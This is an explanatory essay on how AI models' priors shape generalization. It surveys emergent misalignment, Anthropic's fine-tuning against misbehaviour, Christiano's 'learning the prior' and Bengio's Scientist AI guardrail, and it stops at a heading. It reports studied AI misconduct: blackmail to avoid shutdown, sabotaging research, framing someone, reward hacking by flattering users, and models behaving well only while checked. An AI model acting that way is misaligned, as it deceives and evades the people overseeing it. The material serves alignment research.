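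Both methods require the tester to know what to look for. This is easy for planets, because physicists already know the answer, but much harder for a general assistant, where the most important question may be how it will behave when its instructions conflict with someone's interests. An inductive bias probe also takes many rounds of fine-tuning, and Vafa and colleagues could not run it on the commercial models because they lacked access to the weights.

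### Emergent misalignment

Some of the strongest evidence about what large models assume comes from an experiment with an unexpected result, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote such code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, according to a Nature Asia press summary.

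The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers (harmful ones its developers did not intend) to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model proposed that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment". According to Nature Asia, they found it in several leading models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it remains unclear how the behavior spreads from one task to another.

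The control experiments suggest that the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the researchers fine-tuned models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The teaching version still contained the flaws, but whoever wrote the code no longer appeared to be deceiving anyone.

Treating the pretrained model as a mixture of possible characters helps explain this. Suppose it assigns 98.9% probability to a helpful assistant, 1% to a generally malicious one, and 0.1% to one that is malicious only when writing code. When asked for ordinary code, the helpful assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, and the other two write it 80% of the time. After three insecure examples, Bayes' theorem gives the generally malicious character 91% and the one that is malicious only in code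 9%. More such examples would not change this 10-to-1 ratio, because both characters are equally likely to produce them. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, all three characters might be equally likely to supply it, and the helpful one would then keep its 98.9%.

The example shows how a prior can lead a model to learn a broad lesson from narrow training, but its numbers are invented, and a real model does not switch cleanly between characters. GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to about 80% of the questions.

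Later researchers asked why the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about this work, reports that separate fine-tuning runs produced the same internal representation of general misalignment. The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was less sensitive to small disturbances. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that it used a distinction already important to the model. To reach the narrow solution, a model has to learn the same bad behavior and also a rule for when to stop. This account is secondhand and its source has no particular authority, but it agrees with evidence from simpler networks that training favors the solution easiest to represent.

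Intelligibberish also reports that the researchers surveyed AI safety experts beforehand, and that the experts failed to predict the result. A reviewer who relied on expert judgment about the fine-tuning data would probably have approved a dataset of flawed code, seeing it only as a security problem.

### Alignment training that carries over

If bad behavior can spread from a narrow set of examples, good behavior might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model working as an email agent learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and can prevent this by threatening to reveal the employee's affair.

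Kutasov and colleagues considered accidental rewards in later training as a cause of such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When the model used tools and acted by itself in a test, it tended to "revert to the pretraining prior" and treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. As in the example of the threatening computer, such a prompt is closer to fiction than to an office record.

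Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, so part of its good behavior depended on the name "Claude". In the second, training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs made it misbehave significantly less after ordinary conversational training, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other tests.

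The next experiment compared several kinds of fine-tuning data. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
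| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data was the least like the tests, because in its conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it. It was also the most efficient, and the model trained on it did best on a broader automated assessment. Much of the effect depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19%.

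Training on scenarios like the tests was less reliable, because it improved scores on those tests without reducing misbehavior on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This kind of training is a particular problem for reviewers because a model can pass the tests and still have the fault they were meant to detect.

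In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model receives rewards for good responses. But the models still gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude would think, and some difference remained even in Opus 4.5. An auditor who asks a model about its values may therefore get a description of the character it has learned to play, and that character might not govern everything the model does.

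Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not try. This limit also matters to outside reviewers of developers' risk claims. Later evidence from the same company, Anthropic, is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

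These findings are compatible. The successful methods were the best of many that Kutasov and colleagues tried, and those researchers too found that training on examples of good behavior often failed to carry over. It is hard to predict from a dataset how widely its effects will spread. Training on flawed code affected answers about philosophy, in the case of emergent misalignment, while training on thousands of examples of refusing to sabotage a competitor barely affected the rate of sabotage and blackmail.

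### Whether reading the data is enough

The amount of training text makes it hard to audit a model's prior by reading. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 33,000 years to read a trillion words. Reading a random sample helps only with common material. If one document in a million has some troubling feature, a random sample of 10,000 documents has a 99% chance of containing none. Software can search the whole corpus, but someone must first decide what to search for.

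Even reading all of a model's training data would leave much about the model unexplained. Vafa and colleagues knew everything about their planetary data because they had written the simulator. Every orbit obeyed Newton's laws, so a reader of the code would reasonably have expected the model to learn those laws.

Fine-tuning data is short enough to read, but reading it isn't enough to predict its effect, which also depends on what the model learned before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the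 first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

The method also worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues wrote documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on them before fine-tuning it on ordinary conversations. Its rate of misbehavior in tests like Anthropic's fell from 68% to 5%. Fine-tuning that taught the model to reason about the rules, without the earlier documents, reduced the rate only to 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were closer, at 7% with the documents and 14% without them, and the difference almost disappeared with enough fine-tuning data. Reviewers who examine fine-tuning data should therefore also ask for the documents used just before it, which may have a large effect even if they are far fewer than those in the main corpus.

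*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Reading the corpus is still worthwhile because it can reveal errors, missing subjects and material that a developer should remove. It can also suggest causes once a fault has appeared, as stories about dangerous AIs did for Kutasov and colleagues. But the corpus is only the evidence that produced the prior, so reviewers have to test the model to learn which assumptions it drew from that evidence.

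### Comparing architectures

Part of the prior comes from the architecture rather than the corpus. Two developers could train different architectures on the same text and get models that generalize differently. Liu and colleagues produced such a difference by changing how much of an orbit the network had access to. In November 2026, Teney and colleagues wrote of this problem: "We lack descriptors to precisely compare architectures beyond an empirical evaluation."

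One example is the choice between two standard activation functions, GELU and ReLU. Their curves look similar, but GELU is smooth and ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. In experiments with small language models, GELU did better on ordinary language and code, and ReLU did better on mathematics. "Simplicity bias" cannot explain this difference, because most measures of complexity are hard to apply to real models and too coarse to tell one architecture from another.

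The difference involves more than word frequencies. When Teney and colleagues tuned activation functions on text with the tokens in random order, the resulting networks did very poorly on normal text, so useful functions must have captured something about its structure. The effect was also present before training. In one test, they kept almost all of a network at its random starting values and trained only the parts that represent tokens. The network answered 22.3% of mathematics questions correctly with standard functions and 39.5% with tuned ones.

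All these models had 40 million to 120 million weights, and the differences may shrink in larger ones. Teney and colleagues add that researchers can match an architecture to a kind of data in a principled way only in toy settings, and otherwise rely on trial and error. A reviewer can ask for comparisons with other architectures trained on the same data, but for a large model each comparison could require another full pretraining run.

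## Learning a prior that humans can judge

A reviewer can compare architectures to see how their priors differ, but all of those priors may be wrong for the task. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed letting people supply the prior instead. A program would search for a hypothesis that people can read, and people would judge how plausible it is. A network would then only imitate the answers people give when they rely on that hypothesis.

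### Why Christiano thinks networks use the wrong prior

Developers usually fit a network to past examples and then apply it to new ones. In Christiano's example, a network is trained on forecasts from the last few years and then answers questions about the coming years. Its answers depend on its implicit prior, which Christiano thinks is far from what a person would believe after learning everything they could from the old forecasts. Networks therefore need more data than they should, and they can generalize in ways that people would reject.

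Christiano argued in a companion essay, *Better priors as a safety problem*, that the wrong prior is dangerous, in addition to increasing the amount of data that careful and careless developers alike would need. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains the reasoning in detail.

Part of the danger concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. A model trained on checkable questions might learn to answer truthfully, or to give whatever answer looks best to its graders. Both policies do well in training, and the second may be simpler because it deals only with what people can verify. Beth Barnes, who worked on the proposal with Christiano at OpenAI, pointed out in an interview on the podcast AXRP (April 2021) that the second policy also does better whenever the graders make mistakes.

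Labeling mistakes can give a model of the graders a large advantage over a truthful model. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong in ways that a good model of the graders could predict. A truthful model that allows for a 2% error rate gives the whole set of labels a probability of about e⁻⁹⁸, while a model of the graders could give it a probability close to 1. The truthful model would then have the higher posterior probability only if the prior favored it by a factor of more than 10⁴².

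Christiano adds that some AI systems would never need answers to the harder questions. A system whose only goal is to increase a bank balance can easily check its progress. People who want help with goals that are harder to measure would then be at a disadvantage.

The other danger is that a system with a poor prior may learn a better one from its data, along with an agent that uses it. Christiano illustrates this with a clumsy programming language in which every character has to appear ten times, so a 1,000-character program takes 10,000 characters. An interpreter for a sensible language might take 200 characters, or 2,000 in the clumsy language, and the program would then need only its original 1,000. This indirect route takes 3,000 characters in total, so a prior based on length would favor it.

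Christiano argues that a reasoning agent could provide a similar shortcut, because it could work out better assumptions than the outer system started with. If the agent had a goal other than prediction, it might predict well only while people were checking. This is the malign prior argument applied to neural networks. Christiano's remedy is to give the outer system a prior so good that learning another wouldn't help.

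The image classifiers that relied on backgrounds and colors support the claim that networks generalize differently from people. They do not show that networks contain hidden agents, and Christiano thought it was unclear how serious a problem hidden agents would be in practice.

### How the method works

If there were only a few past forecasts, a developer could hire someone to study them all and answer the new questions. If there were too many new questions, the person could answer a random sample, and a network could learn to answer the rest as the person would. The network would have to generalize only between questions from the same source. The harder generalization, from the past to the future, would depend on the person's judgment.

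This fails when the past data run to billions of examples, which nobody could study. Christiano therefore proposes searching for a text, z, that contains the lessons a person would have drawn from them. The best z is the one that maximizes

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is the probability people give to z before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to the correct answer y in case x if they assumed z was true. The sum covers all past cases, but a person only has to consider one case at a time.

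This is Bayes' theorem in logarithms, so the highest-scoring z is the hypothesis a person would consider most probable after updating on all the data.

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, gives a simplified version of the procedure, with an example about dog breeds. The people labeling the photographs know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart. Every husky in the labeled photographs is on snow, but some of the huskies in the new photographs are on grass. Here z is a set of written instructions for recognizing breeds, and the procedure has four steps:

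1. People judge how plausible different instructions are, and how likely each label is for a photograph if the instructions are correct. Two networks learn to predict these judgments.
2. A program searches for the instructions with the highest total score on the labeled photographs.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge those as well, and the networks train on the new judgments.
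4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs. A third network learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

Nothing leads an ordinary network to favor "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" over "a husky is a picture with a lot of white at the bottom". People prefer the first description, even if they have never heard of huskies, because they expect the name of a breed to describe the dog.

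### An example with scores

Suppose the search has narrowed the choice to two rules. The scores below are in nats (natural-log units), so a difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Rule | Log prior | Fit to the data | Total | Total with twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat and ears show the breed | −5 | −20 | −25 | −45 |
| Snow shows the breed | −12 | −15 | −27 | −42 |

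The snow rule fits better, perhaps because people can recognize snow more reliably than a particular kind of coat. A method that considered only fit would choose the snow rule, but the human prior makes the coat rule about seven times as probable.

But the prior counts only once, while the fit counts again for every new photograph. If the developer collects twice as much data of the same kind, the snow rule leads by 3 nats, which makes it about 20 times as probable as the other rule. The two rules are equally probable at 1.4 times the original amount of data, where the snow rule's better fit cancels its 7-nat handicap. Marty and colleagues' formula for shortcuts has the same trade-off but uses the length of a rule instead of human judgment.

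Barnes assumes that the two rules fit equally well, in which case the human prior determines which one is chosen, however much data there is. When the bad rule fits even slightly better, a human prior only delays the mistake, and a different kind of data is more useful. Suppose the doubled dataset also includes one husky on grass. Someone using the snow rule might give the correct label a probability of 1%, a loss of 4.6 nats, and someone using the coat rule might give it 80%, a loss of 0.2. The coat rule then scores higher again, at −45.2 compared with −46.6.

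The size of the prior also matters, but it is hard to measure. Few people could say whether a rule deserves −12 or −15, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two rules is more plausible. In the usual statistical model for such comparisons, a gap of 7 nats means people pick the more plausible rule about 99.9% of the time. With a few hundred comparisons, a developer could not distinguish that gap from one of 10 nats, although the extra 3 nats could decide which rule is selected.

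Christiano also wanted z to express uncertainty. For example, it might state that a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 3. The prior term then becomes a penalty for how much z narrows what people believed before. If they had considered every value from 1 to 5 equally likely, the penalty for this statement would be ln 4, or 1.4 nats. Narrowing the number to a range of 0.01 would raise the penalty to 6 nats. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says that the concrete versions of the proposal still seem to choose a single best hypothesis.

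### What a reviewer could inspect

The winning z is explicit, so a reviewer could read its instructions before anyone used the classifier. The prior is less explicit because it consists of many people's judgments about which hypotheses are plausible. A reviewer would need to know who those people were, what instructions they followed and how often they disagreed. Barnes told AXRP that developers would also have to find out whether people keep following instructions when a system is trying to persuade them not to.

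Human judgment is not always the better prior. People who had seen only ordinary objects would probably have given quantum mechanics a very low score. Only a lot of the right kind of data would overcome that prejudice.

### Hypotheses too long for one reader

Someone who forecasts after reading a few pages of advice may do worse than someone who has practiced for years. Christiano therefore wants z to become much larger, perhaps a library of facts and rules of thumb. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia. The answers would be better than answers from memory, but they would still depend on human judgment.

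Christiano suggests two ways to use a z that nobody can read in full. In amplification, a person divides a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer, and the assistants learn from earlier answers produced in the same way. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The systems might argue about what to predict for a case, assuming everything in z is true, and quote only the relevant passages.

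Barnes gives an example of why debaters would need such a record. Suppose a debater claims that physics problems of a certain type are easier to solve by considering energy than forces, because this has worked better in thousands of past problems. The judge could check this only by going back through the problems. With imitative generalization, a program goes through the data once and records the lesson in z, where debaters can refer to it later.

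The library might be too long to write out, so a second network could produce any part of it on request. Christiano thought that a plain text would probably not work and preferred a tree of summaries, each of which leads to more detailed ones. If every summary led to ten others, a reader could reach any of a trillion passages in twelve steps.

About a year later, Christiano had largely abandoned this idea and expected that z would have to resemble the network it was meant to replace. Barnes had already described such a version, in which z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, such as that a certain neuron detects dogs' ears. People would judge whether the notes and the connections made sense together, and use both to label photographs.

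This form of z can leave some details unexplained. A blind person could not easily identify a husky from written instructions for processing pixels, but could from a list of which detectors had responded to a picture. The notes also have to be accurate. A search might label a snow detector a "husky detector", since this works on the training photographs. Barnes hopes that people would notice that the supposed husky detector received signals about snow and none about ears, tails or fur, and would give that network a low prior.

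Creating such a z would require much the same skill as interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks have learned. Barnes notes the similarity to "microscope AI", Chris Olah's idea of studying a network for its knowledge without ever running it as an agent. But Barnes would search directly for a network people can understand, instead of training one first and explaining it later.

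### Why its parts cannot be judged separately

A person using a huge z to make one prediction needs only the relevant passages. Judging z's prior is harder because it depends on every passage. Suppose z contains 10,000 statements and people consider each one 99.9% likely. If the statements are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.0045%. If they all restate the same fact, it is 99.9%. The log prior is about −10 nats in the first case and −0.001 in the second, although people gave each statement the same probability in both.

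Geoffrey Irving discussed this problem with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger in *Learning the smooth prior* (April 2022). *Notes on Learning the Prior* sets out the argument. Judging the statements one group at a time would require sorting them into independent groups, and Irving doubts that these groups would have clear boundaries. Many networks generate text from points in a continuous space, where a small step usually produces a small change in the sentence. One could move gradually from a sentence about huskies resembling wolves to "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each sentence would be closely related to the next, but the first and last would be unrelated, so any boundary between them would be arbitrary.

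Bowman and colleagues tried something similar with a real network and found that the sentences in between were nearly always grammatical and often stayed close to the topic of their neighbors. But one sequence went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If z asserted both, the probability that everything in z was true would be zero.

Irving also considers whether people could judge small groups of statements and calculate the overall probability from those judgments. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can fail. The statements "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 1 or 4" each have a probability of 1/2, and any two are both true with a probability of 1/4. All three are true if the result is 1, which also has a probability of 1/4. Replacing the last statement with "the result is 2 or 3" leaves the probabilities for single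 statements and pairs the same, but all three can no longer be true together.

A dishonest debater could exploit this by citing accurate figures about every pair to support a false claim about the whole. Shah thinks developers would need some way to stop such arguments. Irving would first like to know when the method fails, so that developers could allow a margin for error. This is a well-defined research problem, but the die example suggests it is not easy, since similar cases exist with any number of statements.

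### Knowledge that people cannot read

Some knowledge may be impossible to write out readably at a reasonable length. Barnes's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Writing out everything it has learned would produce an enormous text, and the people judging it would have little idea what it meant.

The search could also produce a z that only tells people to copy the output of a large neural network. People who followed it would get excellent scores on the training data but would again be relying on the network's old prior. Barnes therefore wants the human prior to heavily penalize such a z, so that one which explains more of what the network knows can score higher.

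The penalty would have to be extremely large. Suppose that people using readable instructions give the correct label a probability of 98%, and the network gives it 99%. The difference is only about 0.01 nats per photograph, but over a million photographs it adds up to about 10,000 nats. To overcome that, people would have to give the instruction "trust the network" a probability below 1 in e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is hard to defend as an honest estimate.

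Developers could forbid black boxes, which would amount to giving them a prior of zero. They would then lose whatever the network had learned that nobody could put into readable form. This is the trade-off between expressiveness and vettability again, and how much developers lose by choosing vettability depends on how much of the network's knowledge people can express. Christiano wanted the method to compete with ordinary training, because developers would otherwise be tempted to go back to the network.

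### The old prior inside the new system

Neural networks would still predict people's judgments during the search and imitate people's labels afterwards, and each network would have its own implicit prior. Christiano argues that a network's prior matters less when its training and test cases come from the same source, and that people can provide more judgments whenever the cases change.

Checking a sample of a network's answers protects against frequent errors more than rare ones. Suppose people check 10,000 answers before the network gives 100,000 more. A harmful behavior that occurs at random once in 100,000 answers has a 90% chance of escaping the check and a 63% chance of occurring at least once in use. In a December 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano accepted that good average performance is not enough when a single decision could do great harm. A network might also learn to detect whether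 people were still checking its answers. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Shah's warning that rewarding a system for generalizing as people do does not guarantee that it will.

The search looks for whatever scores highest, so it may find a z that people would reject but that the network predicting their judgments rates as plausible. Retraining that network during the search should help, provided people judge enough of the new hypotheses.

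There is also a practical problem, because gradient descent works on a network's weights and no such method exists for long passages of English. Christiano suggested having people propose or revise hypotheses and training a network to explore in the same way. Barnes said in 2021 that the researchers had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", although Christiano was vaguely optimistic.

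### Later work

By the end of 2021, Christiano was mainly studying how to translate between an AI system's concepts and human ones. In the December interview, Christiano imagined a system that represents the world as moving atoms. If people trained it to report whether a cat was present, it might instead learn to report whether a person would say one was present. The two answers would differ whenever the person was mistaken or deceived. Christiano considered favoring translations that were simple, fast or consistent, but thought none of these conditions was enough.

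Irving came to think that a useful z would probably have to be a set of network weights, or something with a very similar structure. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal might then become a form of interpretability research, and asks whether researchers should abandon the proposal. In a reply to the post, Irving saw two ways to make it safe. Either the knowledge that people cannot judge must be negligible, or developers must find a way to make a system act only on knowledge that people can understand.

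*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, tests a simpler way of storing what a system learns in readable text. The work, from summer 2025, studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers calculate its rewards. Reinforcement learning stores such tricks in the model's weights. The researchers instead left the weights unchanged and used GEPA, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that earn the most reward.

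They tried three deliberately flawed tasks. In one, simulated users described strange beliefs, and the model earned rewards for agreeing with those who trusted AI uncritically. GEPA produced instructions to look for signs of trust in the user's history and confirm or reject the belief accordingly. Models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned this distinction in their written reasoning. In all three tasks, the instructions that led to frequent reward hacking usually described the hacking, and did so more consistently than the reasoning of models that cheated at similar rates.

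The researchers then used a language model to remove the objectionable parts of the instructions. Cheating generally fell, and performance on what they wanted improved. This resembles Christiano's proposal with the human prior applied at the end, since GEPA optimizes only for reward while it searches. Including a human prior in the search could direct it towards acceptable strategies from the start, leaving less to remove later.

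The experiment also showed that people can read a text and still misjudge its effects. One edited prompt no longer told the model to agree with trusting users, but it still recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm those users' beliefs. The instructions describe only what the search has added. In an early version of another task, the model already avoided criticizing its own work, so the search did not add an instruction to do so. A reviewer who read the final instructions would not learn about assumptions the model had acquired in pretraining.

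Readability reduced performance here too. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The gap narrowed when the researchers gave GEPA examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that some of what such a model has learned can be put into words.

Other researchers have also turned to hypotheses in ordinary language. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal relies on natural-language explanations, and in 2026 Anthropic described training language models to report behaviors they had learned. Anthropic's method achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers had implanted different behaviors, and it uncovered harmful fine-tuning that used innocent-looking data. The reports became more accurate with larger models and more varied training.

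Such a report is much easier to obtain than Barnes's z, but a reviewer has less reason to trust it. People must predict from z, so a false z should score badly on the training data. But a model can behave the same way whether or not its description of itself is correct. Researchers could check the reports on AuditBench because they had implanted the behaviors themselves, whereas a reviewer of a new model would not know what its report had left out.

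## Scientist AI: a safety argument that rests on two priors

Christiano wanted people to judge the hypotheses that guide an AI system. Scientist AI also puts its hypotheses into ordinary language, but a mathematical prior replaces human judgment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing the design with colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero. Its main component is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for such a predictor and argue that training that meets them is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

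The argument needs a prior over statements about the world, which determines what the predictor should learn. It also needs a prior over predictors, which has to make dangerous ones rare before training starts.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), systems that learn to imitate people and optimize for outcomes can become goal-directed without their designers intending it. Scientist AI is meant to avoid imitation by changing the training data. Software would rewrite every source as statements that are either true or false. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems would count as facts. Nearly everything else would become a record that somebody said something, which can be true even when what they said is false. For example, the data might state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed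 in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

The predictor then has to work out which claims are true. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record. If the record is a claim, these statements must include the claim itself. Suppose the prior probability that a compound is toxic is 10%, and a source will call it toxic 60% of the time if it is toxic and 20% of the time if it isn't. If three independent sources call it toxic, the posterior probability is 75%. If two of them copied the first, it is 25%. A model that only imitated its sources might repeat the claim with equal confidence in both cases.

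This depends on the predictor learning the intended meaning of "true". Outside science and mathematics, most of the data would be claims, so the predictor might learn to treat "true" as "widely believed". Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better, because a single fact can account for measurements, translations and many people's statements. They present this as an assumption to test and have not yet written the software that would separate claims from facts.

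### No reward for consequences

A forecast can affect what it predicts. If a trusted system publicly predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. Developers who rewarded the system for forecasts that came true could therefore train it to cause events instead of predicting them.

In Scientist AI, developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its answers. They can't use what happened after release to choose between saved versions, but they may add later observations to the data for a new training run. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, treating a released answer as an outside intervention.

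The formal version of this rule, consequence-invariance, requires that when possible futures the prior treats as equivalent are swapped, the training process behaves in the corresponding way. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down partly in response to predictions. A predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer it towards −5 in the same way. But it could steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the prior contains. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will make uneven errors. They acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to test from outside.

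### The guardrail

Software around the predictor filters its answers. Before releasing an answer, the software uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a harm that the designers have specified. It measures the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.2% with it, the increase is about 0.69, so a system with a threshold of 0.1 would withhold the answer.

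A thousand answers that each add 0.01 would pass this test, but together they could add 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole period of use. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would exceed that limit. They have to assume, or check separately, that even a perfect predictor would stay within it.

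### The prior over statements

The prior over statements, P₀, determines the posterior that the predictor is meant to match. Bengio and colleagues want this prior to be broad and "epistemically neutral". They suggest one that gives some weight to every causal model and more to those with short descriptions. Like Solomonoff's prior, it depends on the language used to write the descriptions.

The Scientist AI safety guarantee does not cover deliberate manipulation. Someone might design P₀, or select the data, so that the correct posterior leads to harm. The predictor could then cause harm while doing exactly what its designers asked.

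An honest mistake in P₀ could have a similar effect, because the definition of a dangerous predictor uses the posterior's own probabilities. Suppose that publishing a chemical procedure would raise the real chance of an accident from 0.1% to 10%, but the posterior shows no increase. A predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would release the procedure and would count as safe under the theory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

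They also respond to the worry that a hostile hypothesis might dominate the posterior. They argue that a posterior can describe a malicious agent without being one, and that if it predicts the agent's harmful acts, the guardrail will withhold more answers. This is reasonable if the hypothesis predicts the harm accurately. But the hostile hypothesis in Christiano's malign prior argument could falsely predict, at the crucial moment, that a harmful action is safe, and the guardrail would rely on that prediction.

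### The prior over predictors

Even with a good posterior as its target, training might stop early or pass through a dangerous predictor on the way. That risk depends on the second prior, the initialization distribution μ, which gives the probability of each predictor before training, when the network has random weights. Developers can write down the distribution of the weights, but not the behavior it favors.

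Dangerous predictors must be rare among competent networks, not just among all networks, because most random networks are useless and therefore harmless. Suppose one random network in a trillion is competent, and half of the competent ones are dangerous. Only one network in two trillion is dangerous, but a training method that finds competent networks could produce a dangerous one half the time.

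Bengio and colleagues therefore divide predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under the initialization distribution. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction within a band. The main theorem states that at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

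| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 1 |

The last row is empty, because every probability is at most 1.

The proof uses a weighted average. Suppose there are two bands, with initial dangerous fractions of 10⁻⁹ at high loss and 10⁻¹⁰ at low loss, and training multiplies each by at most 1,000. If 99% of training runs end in the low-loss band, the total probability of danger is at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. This is within the theorem's limit of 10⁻⁶, which holds however the runs are split between the bands.

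The theorem is correct, but all the difficulty is in its two inputs. Requiring C_bad to be finite achieves little, because a factor of a billion is finite and would let training turn a fraction of 10⁻⁹ into a certainty.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. They expect the predictor to approach the posterior given enough computation, so the system will eventually be safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This result still needs the first prior but not the second, and it doesn't show that a predictor is safe if developers release it before training it enough.

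### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to send each of them 100 harmful replies, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

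Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. The same weights produce all of a network's answers, so its errors are likely to be related. If one predictor in 1,000 consistently underestimated the harm of flattery, then about one in 1,000 might make all 10,000 errors. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training had broad effects, makes this concern more serious.

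An appendix to the paper gives a geometric version of the argument. It treats each predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for every independent way of being wrong. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them matter for a particular harm, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 5% of its squared error lies in those 100. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is 1%, and the chance of reaching 5% is below 10⁻⁸⁹.

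But the directions may not be equally likely. If harmful errors have little effect on the loss, they may be common among predictors with the same loss. The average share could then be 5% instead of 1%, and reaching the threshold would be normal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can collapse this way. The initialization can help if predictions start near 50%, because the predictor then initially reports a high risk of harm, which makes the guardrail cautious. This may help less later, because an accurate predictor has to give low probabilities to most harms.

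### Checking the two terms

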